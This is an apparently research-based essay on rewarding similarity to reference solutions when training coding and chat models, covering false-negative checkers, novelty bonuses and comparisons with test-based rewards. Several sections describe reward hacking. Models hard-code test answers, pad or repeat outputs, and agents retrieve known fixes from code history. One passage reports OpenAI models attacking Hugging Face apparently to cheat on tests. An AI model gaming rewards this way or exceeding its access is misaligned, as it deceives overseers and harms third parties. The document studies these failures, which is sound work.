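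Some patches pass the tests without cheating and are still wrong. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined patches that three coding tools had written and SWE-bench Verified had counted as correct. The benchmark runs only some of each project's tests. When the researchers ran all of them, 7.8 per cent of the patches failed. They then used a language model to write tests that would distinguish each patch from the developer's, and found that 29.6 per cent behaved differently. They inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 28.6 per cent certainly incorrect. From this they estimate that about 11 per cent of all passing patches were wrong.

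Wrong patches also reach training data. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 873 patches from the data that trained an open coding model. All had passed their tests and differed in wording from the stored fix. When Rajan ran each patch beside that fix, 169 gave a different result on a case described in the bug report. A language model classified 60 of the 169 as wrong, 91 as harmless and 18 as unclear. A second model classified 88 as wrong, and no person checked either model's classifications. Some of the wrong patches checked for the tests' inputs and returned prepared answers, much like the hard-coded `return 3` in the one-line example.

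A similarity reward would have discouraged these patches only if they resembled the stored fix less than the good patches did. According to the first review, only about one in 15 of the 873 patches was wrong, so a difference in wording is weak evidence of an error. In 15 of the harmless cases, the model's patch followed the bug report more closely than the stored fix did.

Close resemblance is also weak evidence of correctness. In the sample that Wang and colleagues inspected, 46.8 per cent of the differences in behaviour came from implementations that were similar to the developer's but diverged from it. They also describe a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, which wrongly reported that a point had imaginary coordinates. The developer corrected the check, whereas one tool's patch switched it off in the affected mode, so the library would accept points that really did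 have imaginary coordinates. Yet the two repaired passages have a *difflib* ratio of 0.88, ignoring indentation and line breaks. A similarity reward discourages strange-looking exploits more than it discourages errors in ordinary-looking code.

Another of Rajan's results is more favourable to similarity. Rajan asked a language model for patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, and did not show it the stored fix. In 28 of 91 passing attempts, the model returned the stored fix anyway. When a bug is small, the shortest patch that passes may be the correct one, in which case preferring familiar repairs does little harm.

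Both studies detected wrong patches by comparing their behavior, rather than their text, with that of the reference solution. This method doesn't penalize a model for writing a correct repair in its own way. However, it requires running the code, which many developers hoped to avoid by rewarding textual similarity.

### How models game similarity scores

The main objection to using similarity as a brake is that models can exploit a similarity measure too. In the second half of the 2010s, researchers rewarded translation, captioning and summarization systems, including a summarization system by Romain Paulus and colleagues, for overlap with reference texts. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts that these rewards led models to produce relevant words without fluent sentences. Researchers reduced the problem significantly by mixing in ordinary supervised training,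 adding hand-written rewards, and replacing word overlap with measures of meaning. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues instead trained summarization models with a reward learned from people's preferences between summaries. They also used the preference data to analyse how well ROUGE, a word-overlap measure, agreed with human judgement.

The problem persists where developers have no better measure. In *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026) based their reward on SARI, which uses reference simplifications to score the words that a system adds, deletes and keeps. Before any reinforcement learning, their model often failed to stop writing, and these outputs often scored higher than the same outputs cut short. The surplus text could lower the deletion score, but it also contained more word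 sequences that happened to match the reference.

To prevent training from reinforcing this habit, Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues subtracted 0.5 for copying the original sentence unchanged, unless the reference did the same, and multiplied the reward by a length penalty:

penalty = 1 if ΔL ≤ 5, and e^(−4ΔL / L) otherwise

Here L is the length of the reference in words and ΔL is how many words longer the output is. For a 20-word reference, a 25-word output keeps its full reward, while a 30-word output loses 86 per cent. During training, the share of outputs that triggered the penalty fell from almost half to between 0 and 5 per cent. The model trained on English data also improved on both Catalan benchmarks, from 47.75 to 50.41 and from 43.31 to 44.50. These are also SARI scores, and the researchers acknowledge that SARI agrees poorly with human judgement.

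Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues closed this loophole before the model could learn to exploit it, but other models have learned similar exploits in training. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model that describes people's emotions produced long strings of emotion words, because each extra word was another chance to match the reference. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for writing criticisms that resembled those of human reviewers. When the reward was based on recall, the share of the human criticisms that the model covered, the model wrote far too many criticisms. Under F1, which also accounts for precision, it eventually repeated the same criticism again and again.

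Jiang and colleagues measured how much such gaming can lower performance. With their full method, a small model averaged 31.1 on five benchmarks of open-ended tasks. When they replaced the ordered comparison of key words with a simple count of how many appeared, the model padded its answers to include more key words and its average fell to 17.8, no better than the 18.1 it averaged without any key-word reward.

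In all these cases, extra text raised the reward with little or no penalty. Suppose the reference has 20 words and a padded output of 100 words includes all of them in order. Its recall is 1, but its ROUGE-L with equal weight on recall and precision is 0.33. A 20-word output that shares 15 words in order scores 0.75 on both. Measuring precision as well as recall removes the simplest exploit, but the repeated criticisms show that a measure must also count each match only once. Optimization leads safely back to the reference solution only if the measure gives every other output a lower score.

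Still, these exploits only produced bad writing. A reader soon notices padding or repetition, and neither affects anything outside the text. Exploits by agents can be far more serious. Rogero describes how OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and several other victims in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests.

However, the contrast is partly due to what the models were able to do. The models that gamed word overlap could only write text, while the OpenAI models could run commands and reach other computers. A text-only model rewarded by a flawed test couldn't have attacked anyone either. Poor code is also harder to notice than poor text and may do damage once somebody installs it, as the SymPy patch shows.

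### Actions that the comparison leaves out

Before submitting a patch, a coding agent may open files, run programs and connect to other computers. A similarity reward compares only the submitted patch with the reference solution, so none of these actions affects the score directly. An agent that deleted someone's data while producing a patch that resembled the reference would still receive a high reward. *The Verification Horizon* makes the same criticism of test-based rewards, which usually depend only on the final state of the code.

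However, the two kinds of reward encourage different misconduct. If tests don't contribute to the reward, an agent has no reason to tamper with them, but it gains a lot by finding the reference solution, which agents are already good at. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a training run at the AI company Poolside in which the benchmark score rose by 20 per cent over a weekend. The agent had found reference solutions in the stored history of the code, and after the company removed that history, a review uncovered further exploits. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at the coding company Cursor, reports that 63 per cent of one leading model's successful repairs on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving the known fix rather than working it out.

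The Qwen team's analysis of its training data also supports this. After the team closed several known loopholes, attempts that tampered with tests or the evaluation software passed less often than average. Attempts that retrieved a solution made up 4.3 per cent of the total, but 72.3 per cent of them passed, compared with 60.0 per cent of all attempts.

If an agent can search for the reference solution, a similarity reward encourages it to retrieve and submit that solution, which is one of the most common unexpected strategies the reward was supposed to discourage. The retrieved fix earns more than a working fix the agent wrote itself, unless the two happen to use the same wording, whereas a test would reward both equally.

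Developers can make the reference solution harder to find. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing later history and files that could reveal it, and giving no reward to passing patches that a judge model identified as hacks. The Qwen team also removed later history and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it, but found that agents could still discover shortcuts it had not anticipated, so it began monitoring their actions. A similarity reward would need the same protections, so it can't replace them.

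A model that writes its whole patch in a single reply, without tools, cannot look for the reference. Similarity is most dependable as a brake in that setting, but an unexpected strategy can also do the least harm there during training.

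## The case that similarity taxes capability

Rewarding similarity to a reference solution discourages unexpected improvements as well as unexpected exploits. Most programming tasks have many correct solutions, and reinforcement learning can find ones that differ from the reference because the model tries many approaches and training reinforces those that work. Under a similarity reward, the model gradually stops producing outputs that depart from the reference, so training can't reinforce the ones that would have been better.

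In the one-line example, the reference solution finds the smallest item by sorting the whole list, which takes nearly 20 million comparisons for a million items in random order. The alternative, `return min(items)`, takes just under a million. The similarity reward therefore discourages a solution that is faster as well as different. A test that checks only the result would score both solutions equally, so the model could keep using the faster one, and developers who cared about speed could add a time limit. No similarity score can reward an improvement on the reference, because the reference already has the highest possible score.

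Rewarding similarity can reduce capability in two ways. A checker may reject a correct answer because of its form, or the reward may penalize a correct solution for using a different method. Rewards that compare only final answers have just the first problem, while those that compare whole patches or proofs have both.

### Correct answers in the wrong form

Even good answer checkers reject many correct answers because of their form. For *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based maths checker had rejected, and had two language models recheck them. The two models agreed that 38.5 per cent of the answers were correct, and when the researchers inspected 200 of these by hand, they disagreed with only one. The most common cause of these mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the submitted answer or the reference answer. Formatting differences,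 such as missing spaces, and notation differences, such as an inequality in place of an interval, came next.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that three popular rule-based checkers were almost never wrong when they accepted an answer, but rejected 14 per cent of correct answers on average. If a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly and a checker rejects 14 per cent of those answers along with all the wrong ones, 36 per cent of the checker's rejections are mistakes.

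The checkers also did worse with stronger models. According to Huang and colleagues, this is because only stronger models solve the complex questions whose correct answers the rules reject. If that pattern continues, false negatives will become a bigger problem as models improve. On general science questions, the rules accepted fewer than 60 per cent of correct answers.

These errors matter in GRPO partly because the model learns nothing from a prompt if every output in its group gets the same reward. Xu and colleagues trained two models on 5,000 hard questions and used language models to recheck their outputs during training. About 20 per cent of all outputs were false negatives. Early in training, the checker found no correct output for 50 per cent of the prompts, while the language models found none for 35 per cent. So for 15 per cent of the prompts, the model had solved the problem at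 least once but learned nothing from it.

Both teams then tried to fix the reward by using a small language model to recheck whatever the rules rejected. The table gives average scores on maths benchmarks.

| Study and model in training | Rules only | Rules and a second check | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8% | 54.5% | 6% |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.2% | 60.0% | 6% |
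| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0% | 57.3% | 26% |

A loss of two or three points is modest, and the figures from Xu and colleagues probably overstate the loss for ordinary training. They chose training questions that had already produced false negatives, and one of their four benchmarks consists of questions whose answers are hard to check. On that benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 58.6 to 68.7 per cent. On the other three, its average rose only from 49.5 to 49.7 per cent, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rose from 55.3 to 56.9. But the researchers graded those three with the original rules, which would have missed any correct answers in an unrecognized form.

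Developers can also avoid false negatives by training only on questions with simple answers, but this can lower performance. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 such questions, it scored 53.0 per cent on the hard-to-check benchmark, below both of the other runs. A more permissive checker, meanwhile, can make reward hacking possible again. Huang and colleagues found that some language models fine-tuned to check answers were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to fool during training. These models sometimes accepted empty characters or garbled text as correct.

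### Correct solutions by a different method

The game of Go is a well-known example of how a preference for human methods can limit capability. DeepMind's first AlphaGo program started from human play. Silver (2016) describes a network that was trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server and predicted the expert's next move 57.0 per cent of the time in unseen games. AlphaGo then improved by playing against itself, and a version of it beat a world champion. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and started from random play. DeepMind (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten the champion.

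That score doesn't isolate the effect of human games, since the two programs also differed in design. The AlphaGo Zero team therefore trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught network but played Go worse. A reward for matching the expert's move would have ranked the weaker player higher, because it gives no credit for a move better than the expert's.

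But Go is unusually well suited to exploration. Its rules determine who has won, so a move that wins games is good even if it looks strange. Passing the tests is weaker evidence that a strange patch is good, because the patch may be an exploit, as the hard-coded `return 3` was. AlphaGo Zero shows how much a system can gain by departing from human examples when its reward is reliable, but rewards for software are much less reliable than the rules of Go.

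Experiments with code show a smaller and less consistent loss of capability. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same hard programming problems with GRPO, changing only the reward. One reward was similarity, another was execution, and a third was static checking, which analyses the code for errors without running it. The table averages their results on five benchmarks, two of which are versions of others with extra tests.

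| Model | Before training | Similarity | Static checking | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 71.1% | 69.9% | 70.0% | 72.6% |
| Seed-Coder | 70.7% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| DiffuCoder | 53.9% | 53.2% | 55.5% | 52.2% |
| Dream-Coder | 58.8% | 57.3% | 61.4% | 59.4% |

Training on similarity left three of the four models slightly worse than before, while training on execution improved three of them. The exception, DiffuCoder, did worse with execution than with similarity. Like Dream-Coder, it is a diffusion model, which refines a whole program in steps instead of writing it from left to right. Many of the differences are only a few problems. On HumanEval+, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 138 before training, 131 after training on similarity and 140 after training on execution.

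The results for static checking suggest that not running the code is only part of the problem with similarity. Static checking doesn't run the code either, yet it had a higher average than similarity for all four models, although the lead was negligible for the first two. It also leaves the choice of method to the model, because it doesn't compare the program with a reference.

*Nemotron-Cascade* tests the weakness more specifically. For software repair, it compares its usual reward for similarity in meaning with one for similarity in wording, and the meaning-based reward works better. Setting all scores below 0.5 to zero improved training with the wording-based reward but not with the meaning-based one. In other words, once a patch looks very different from the developer's, its exact similarity score is a poor guide to its quality. Setting low scores to zero removes this misleading information,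 but a correct patch with an unusual approach still gets no reward.

Wei and colleagues, who also rewarded similarity in wording, acknowledge that their reward may keep the model from exploring other solutions that work equally well. How much this matters depends on the bug. A typing error may have only one sensible fix, while a slow database query may have a dozen, some of them better than the developer's.

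### Rewarding unusual solutions

If a preference for familiar solutions reduces capability, a preference for unusual ones might increase it. Several teams tested this in 2026. They all gave extra credit for unusual outputs only when those outputs were correct, because otherwise the easiest way to earn it would be to write nonsense.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, sampled eight outputs per problem and asked a larger language model to group them by overall strategy, ignoring differences in wording or algebra. Solving a quadratic equation by factoring and solving it with the quadratic formula would count as different strategies. They then changed the GRPO advantage to

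new advantage = GRPO advantage / f^α

where f is the number of outputs in the group that use the same strategy and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. Suppose six of the eight outputs are correct, five with one strategy and one with another. Ordinary GRPO gives each of the six an advantage of +0.58. With α = 1, the five similar outputs get +0.12 each and the unusual one keeps its +0.58, so the two strategies receive the same total reinforcement.

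The benefit appears mainly in pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Extra attempts add little unless the model varies its strategy. Hu and colleagues averaged pass@k over all values of k up to 64. For Qwen2.5-7B on problems from AIME, an American maths competition, the average was 0.131 before reinforcement learning, 0.116 after training on correctness alone and 0.160 with the adjustment for rare strategies.

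The drop from 0.131 to 0.116 complicates the case against similarity. Pass-or-fail training can narrow a model's outputs, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* also found, so some of the narrowing that critics might blame on a reference solution would happen without one. This doesn't always happen, since training the same model on correctness raised the average from 0.212 to 0.228 on physics problems.

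Hu and colleagues also checked whether the strategies really differed. They collected the published methods for 20 AIME problems and looked for them in 32 outputs per problem. Their trained model covered more of the methods than the original model on four problems and the same number on the other sixteen. On one geometry problem, it found all five known methods, while the original model found two.

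Unusual reasoning can also help with problems unlike those in training. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and tested it on olympiad maths. They began with supervised fine-tuning on worked puzzles, then ran reinforcement learning with and without a novelty bonus. The bonus depended on how improbable the reasoning was under the fine-tuned model. To measure this, they averaged the negative log-probabilities of the 100 least expected tokens in each output, because most of the roughly 25,000 tokens were predictable. They then compared the score with those of other correct outputs for the same puzzle:

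bonus = 0.1 × (novelty − mean novelty) / standard deviation

with the fraction limited to between −2 and 2. The results on 100 hard maths problems were as follows:

| | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 16.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.7% | 23.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without the bonus | 2.8% | 29.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with the bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% |

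The bonus added 7 points to pass@32 but almost nothing to pass@1, the chance of succeeding on a single attempt. An analysis of the model's reasoning suggests why. Without the bonus, the model proposed tentative ideas 70 per cent less often after reinforcement learning and abandoned lines of reasoning 80 per cent less often. Trying and dropping ideas rarely helps when the usual approach works, as it often did on the training puzzles by then, but it matters when the usual approach fails. With the bonus, the model abandoned lines of reasoning as often as it had before reinforcement learning.

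The model with the variety bonus did worse on two of the four kinds of training puzzle and better on the other two. On one of the kinds where it did worse, it solved 46.0 per cent, against 79.5 per cent without the bonus. The experiment covers only one model, and the 7 points correspond to seven problems.

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, even the reward without the bonus depended partly on similarity, because it gave partial credit for the share of the final puzzle board that matched the solution. But only the final board was scored this way, and the reasoning narrowed even though no reward compared it with anything.

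A third method is almost the reverse of a similarity reward. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gave each correct output a bonus that shrank as its meaning came closer to that of any other output the model had written for the same problem. For a model of 1.7 billion parameters, this bonus alone raised average pass@1 by 4.0 points and pass@16 by 4.2 points over GRPO on six maths benchmarks, so variety during training improved single attempts as well.

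In all three cases, the researchers compared a novelty bonus with training on correct answers, and none rewarded similarity to a whole reference solution. Their results show that variety is valuable and that ordinary training tends to reduce it. Rewarding similarity to one solution would probably reduce variety further, but these experiments don't measure by how much.

### How models adapt to a faulty checker

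The main reply to the critics is that a model can learn what a checker accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random from systematic errors. A random error is equally likely for every correct output, or for every wrong one. A systematic error depends on a property of the prompt or the output, such as its format, so the model can learn to avoid or exploit it.

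Researchers trained two models to add and subtract decimals, a task for which every correct answer was known, and introduced errors into the checker. In one run, the checker rejected correct answers that contained a common marker for displayed formulas. The models stopped using the marker and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. In a more extreme run, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first meant rejecting almost every correct answer. One model switched to Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

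False positives did much more damage. When the checker accepted wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one, it was soon accepting almost everything, and the models stopped improving. Similarity rewards could have a similar problem, because they also give credit for near misses. The parallel isn't exact, since a graded similarity score still gives a closer answer more reward, whereas this checker rewarded every answer it accepted equally. But the result suggests that rewarding the wrong `return sorted(items)[1]` may be more harmful than giving too little reward to the correct `min` line.

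Models can tolerate a fair amount of random error too. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on short Python problems and sometimes reversed all the test results for a group of outputs, so that passes became failures and vice versa. With 20 per cent of groups reversed, the average score stayed within 1 point of the 89.0 per cent it reached without errors. It fell by about 2 points with 30 per cent reversed, and dropped substantially at 40 per cent. The evaluation used only 90 problems, and given the uncertainty, the true loss at 20 per cent could be as large as 2.9 points.

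The arithmetic of GRPO explains much of this tolerance. Reversing every result in a group changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

so at p = 0.2 the model still gets 60 per cent of the correct signal, pointing in the right direction. Reversing results for individual outputs was more harmful. At a rate of 10 per cent, the model's best score was 86.4 per cent, compared with 89.1 when whole groups were reversed and 90.0 without errors.

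But this is weak evidence for similarity rewards. In these experiments, the errors changed each time the model saw a prompt, so they tended to cancel out. Plesner and colleagues note that they did not model persistent blind spots. Rewarding similarity to a reference solution creates that kind of error, because the same correct alternative gets a low score every time the model produces it.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) likewise conclude that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. They also report that false negatives can lower final performance as well as delay learning, and they classify the result from *TinyV* as a case of both. This suggests that the models in *TinyV* didn't fully adapt to the checker within the training they received. Real maths questions involve many forms of answer, so a model has more to learn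 than avoiding one marker.

### Why changing a method costs more than changing a format

Models adapt easily to a preferred format for three reasons. The model usually produces the accepted format now and then, so training has something to reinforce. The same format works for every prompt, so thousands of prompts reinforce the same change. And changing the format doesn't change the underlying solution, so a model that switches from decimals to fractions can still solve the problem.

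Requiring a particular method can hinder learning more than requiring a particular format. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 40 per cent of the time, but only a tenth of its correct answers are in the accepted format. Then 4 per cent of its outputs earn a reward, and 28 per cent of groups of eight contain at least one rewarded output. The model can learn from that, and once it adopts the format, it earns a reward for every problem it solves. If the reward instead requires the reference solution's method, which the model uses successfully in one output out of a thousand, fewer than 1 per cent of groups contain a rewarded output. Egashira and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which a checker rejects every answer from a whole domain and the model learns nothing there.

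Even a model that learns the reference method may perform worse as a result. If it succeeds 40 per cent of the time with its own method and only 10 per cent with the reference method, switching to earn the similarity reward lowers its real performance. Rewarding a format doesn't have this effect, because the model can adopt the format without giving up anything it needs to solve problems.

Reference solutions also vary in method. One developer fixes a crash by checking the input, and another fixes a similar crash by changing the function that produced the input. The model may be unable to tell from the bug report which approach the developer chose, so it can't learn a rule for satisfying the reward, as it can when the reward is for following a format. It can only favour whatever approach is most often close to the reference. If a reference is wrong or out of date, adapting to it also makes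 the model worse.

A graded similarity score avoids the shortage of rewarded outputs. But if no output uses the developer's method, training reinforces incidental resemblances to the developer's code, such as variable names and the order of lines, whether or not the repairs work.

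## The view that similarity is a good enough signal

Most developers who reward similarity want an affordable training signal and consider its bias toward familiar solutions a minor side effect. On this view, the reward only has to rank a model's outputs roughly correctly, often enough for the model to improve. A model that learns to repair thousands of bugs gains far more than it loses by writing conventional repairs.

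This view holds only if training on similarity produces real improvement and rewards that take more resources don't do much better. The evidence for improvement is fairly strong, at least for software repair and chat. It is less clear how similarity compares with the more resource-intensive rewards.

### Learning to repair bugs without running code

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, to repair software without running any of its patches during training. They collected public GitHub activity from January 2015 to August 2024, copied 4.6 million code repositories, and assembled about 24 million pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project accepted. After removing automated and unusable ones, they had about 11 million. From these they selected bug fixes that came with a written bug report. They excluded every project that appears in SWE-bench, the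 benchmark they used for evaluation.

Each prompt contained the bug report and the full text of several files, including some the developer had not changed. In earlier experiments the prompts had contained only the files that needed changing, and the model learned to edit every file it saw. The reward was the *difflib* ratio between the model's patch and the developer's, or −1 for output in the wrong format.

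Training lasted 1,600 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 patches for each of 32 bugs, or about 819,000 patches in total. An execution-based reward would have required a working environment for every project the bugs came from and a test run for almost every patch.

To measure the effect on repair alone, Wei and colleagues gave each model the files that needed changing and asked for one patch for each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

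| Model | Correct format | Bugs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, one attempt | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3, majority vote over 20 attempts | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| After training on similarity | 95.6% | 34.8% |

The rise from 5.4 to 34.8 per cent overstates how much the model learned about repairing bugs. The original model wrote 61 patches in the correct format, and 27 of them worked. The trained model wrote 478, and 174 worked. The success rate among well-formed patches fell from 44 to 36 per cent. The model didn't necessarily get worse at repair, since the original probably managed the format mainly on easier bugs. But much of the improvement came from learning the format, which the −1 penalty trained directly.

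The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more informative because both trained models had mastered the format. The model trained on similarity repaired 26 more bugs than the fine-tuned model, but their training data also differed. The fine-tuned model learned from reasoning and edits written by Llama 3.3 and filtered using the developers' patches, as well as from general coding and chat examples.

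Wei and colleagues also trained a version that received a reward of 1 for matching the developer's whole patch exactly and 0 for any other well-formed patch. Its average reward was still about zero at the end of training, because real patches vary too much to match character for character. In effect, it learned only from the format penalty. It became about as good at the format as the main model but repaired fewer bugs, so the main model must also have learned something about repair from partial credit for similarity.

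Wei and colleagues didn't train a model with an execution-based reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much one would have added. They also used KL regularization, so the similarity reward wasn't the only thing keeping the model close to familiar behaviour. Their warning about alternative repairs still applies, and they name execution as a next step.

Their best-known result, 41.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, did involve running code. The model had to find the relevant files itself, but it wrote 500 patches for each bug, and a program ran tests to choose among them. The score was 33.6 per cent with 20 patches per bug and 40.0 per cent with 160, so training on similarity had evidently left enough variety for extra attempts to help. Using tests only after training makes the practitioners' case more plausible, because developers can train on similarity, which needs no environments, and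 run tests only for bugs that someone wants fixed. But tests can only select a good repair if the model produces one, so any variety lost in training still matters.

### Rewarding chat answers with BLEU

Chang and colleagues found that BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences developed for machine translation, matches people's preferences surprisingly often, despite its poor reputation for evaluating open-ended writing. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one, and had several strong language models write reference answers. BLEU with five references gave the higher score to the user's choice 74.2 per cent of the time. A learned reward model with 27 billion parameters did so 77.6 per cent of the time according to the paper's main analysis, or 75.6 per cent according to its introduction.

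Always choosing the longer answer agreed with users 65.1 per cent of the time. BLEU beat this simple rule by about nine points, and the large reward model scored one to three points higher than BLEU. BLEU's advantage depended on good references, and it did worse than the length rule when a weak model wrote them. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score agreed with users more often than either did alone, which suggests the two make different mistakes.

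In a larger sample of about 18,000 comparisons, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code but did poorly on maths and reasoning. Chang and colleagues suggest that it did poorly on maths because equivalent expressions often look different. The result for code is weaker than it sounds, because it is based on which answer users preferred rather than which program worked.

Chang and colleagues then trained with BLEU as the reward, using 5,000 prompts with one reference answer each. The table gives average scores on four chat benchmarks graded by a language model.

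| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| SFT, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many steps as the reinforcement learning | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| 8-billion-parameter reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

For the larger Qwen model, training with BLEU as the reward came within 1.3 points of training with the reward model. A random reward barely helped, so the gain came from what BLEU measures. But supervised fine-tuning for the same number of steps beat BLEU on both Qwen models and matched it on Llama. Chang and colleagues note that the two methods are too different for a strictly fair comparison, but a developer who already has good reference answers might do just as well by training the model to imitate them.

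Reinforcement learning with BLEU had other advantages. The 7-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 686 tokens, compared with 947 after supervised fine-tuning. Its factual claims were also more accurate when checked against web searches. On LongFact, a set of questions requiring long factual answers, it scored 89.0, compared with 87.0 for the version trained with a reward model and 81.6 for the fine-tuned model.

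Chang and colleagues also checked whether training with a single reference had made the model less creative. On the creative tasks in one benchmark, the BLEU-trained model scored 66.7 and the version trained with a reward model scored 67.2, up from 51.3 before training. The test scored each answer separately, so it didn't measure whether the answers had become more alike.

Jiang and colleagues later used BLEU as a baseline for their own method, and it did less well. Their version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 11.6 on five benchmarks before training, 31.6 after training with BLEU, 36.3 with supervised fine-tuning and 37.3 with a reward model. BLEU still produced more than three quarters of the reward model's improvement, but it trailed the reward model by 5.7 points instead of 1.3.

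The choice of prompts may explain part of the difference. Jiang and colleagues chose theirs at random from a filtered collection, while Chang and colleagues started with 50,000 and kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. In a smaller test with 1,000 prompts, their model scored 45.3 after training on low-BLEU prompts, 40.7 after training on random ones, and 33.4 after training on prompts where its answers already resembled the references. The last score is slightly lower than before training. When all the answers in a group are close to the reference, their BLEU scores probably differ mostly because of wording, and GRPO magnifies these differences by dividing by their standard deviation.

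The savings also depend on what BLEU replaces. Chang and colleagues found that it can score an answer up to 48 times faster than the 8-billion-parameter reward model. But scoring takes little of the total training time. In the runs by Jiang and colleagues, an average step took 122 seconds with BLEU and 132 seconds with a reward model of the same size, a saving of 7 per cent. BLEU saves more when it removes the need to collect human preferences and train a reward model, or to run a container for every patch.

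### Similarity of meaning and the comparison with tests

If similarity only has to be good enough, a better measure of it shouldn't change the results much. *Nemotron-Cascade* measures this change in the comparison mentioned in the previous section, between similarity in wording and similarity in meaning. The team started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning on maths or code, and used a much larger coding model, Kimi-Dev-72B, to judge similarity in meaning. They also tried setting scores below 0.5 to zero.

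The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified bugs that the model repaired, averaged over four attempts, and the share it repaired in at least one of the four (pass@4). The model received either the files that needed changing or the four most relevant files that a search found.

| Reward | Known files | pass@4 | Retrieved files | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.7% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 54.4% |
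| Text overlap | 42.6% | 57.0% | 41.2% | 54.0% |
| Text overlap, low scores set to zero | 42.8% | 58.0% | 41.6% | 55.2% |
| Meaning | 43.0% | 58.6% | 42.3% | 56.4% |
| Meaning, low scores set to zero | 42.9% | 57.0% | 42.1% | 56.8% |

Rewarding similarity in meaning beat rewarding text overlap by 0.4 points with known files and 1.1 points with retrieved ones, or about two and six bugs out of 500. With retrieved files, rewarding text overlap alone produced more than two thirds of the improvement achieved with the 72-billion-parameter judge. These results support the practitioners' view, although the improvement from training was small.

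The pass@4 figures are less favourable to text overlap. With retrieved files, rewarding text overlap raised the average success rate by 2.4 points but slightly lowered pass@4, while rewarding similarity in meaning raised pass@4 by 2.0 points. Text overlap would produce this pattern if it narrowed the model's range of repairs, because the model would succeed more often on bugs it could already repair without learning to repair new ones. But with known files, text overlap also raised pass@4, so the evidence for narrowing is weak.

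Setting low scores to zero helped when similarity was measured by text overlap, because low overlap scores are a poor guide to a patch's quality. One patch may score 0.40 and another 0.30 only because the first shares more brackets and variable names with the developer's patch, yet GRPO will reinforce the first over the second.

In the one-line example from earlier, a threshold of 0.5 also strengthens the brake. The reward for the hard-coded `return 3` falls from 0.45 to 0, and its advantage falls from −1.22 to −1.37. The correct `return min(items)` scores 0.70, and its advantage rises from −0.01 to +0.37. The wrong near-copy, `return sorted(items)[1]`, still has the highest advantage, at +1.00. The correct solution benefits only because it scores above the threshold. A correct solution that scored 0.45 would get the same reward as the exploit.

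*Nemotron-Cascade* also shows that rewarding similarity can improve a model without the safeguard of KL regularization, which the results of Wei and colleagues had left in doubt. It used no KL regularization in its software-repair stage, which raised the share of bugs repaired by the final 14-billion-parameter model from 39.6 to 43.1 per cent.

That is slightly higher than the 42.2 per cent of DeepSWE-32B, a larger model trained with tests as the reward. But the two models differed in their starting points, data and tools, and the smaller one had already received execution-based training on contest problems. Its score is evidence that a team can build a competitive model with similarity as the reward in the final stage, but not that similarity teaches as much as tests do.

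The experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, described in the previous section, is a better comparison because only the reward changed. Rewarding execution beat rewarding similarity by at most 2.7 points, which is consistent with the practitioners' view, but rewarding similarity also left three of the four models worse than before training. For short programming problems with tests available, the similarity reward wasn't good enough to be worth using.

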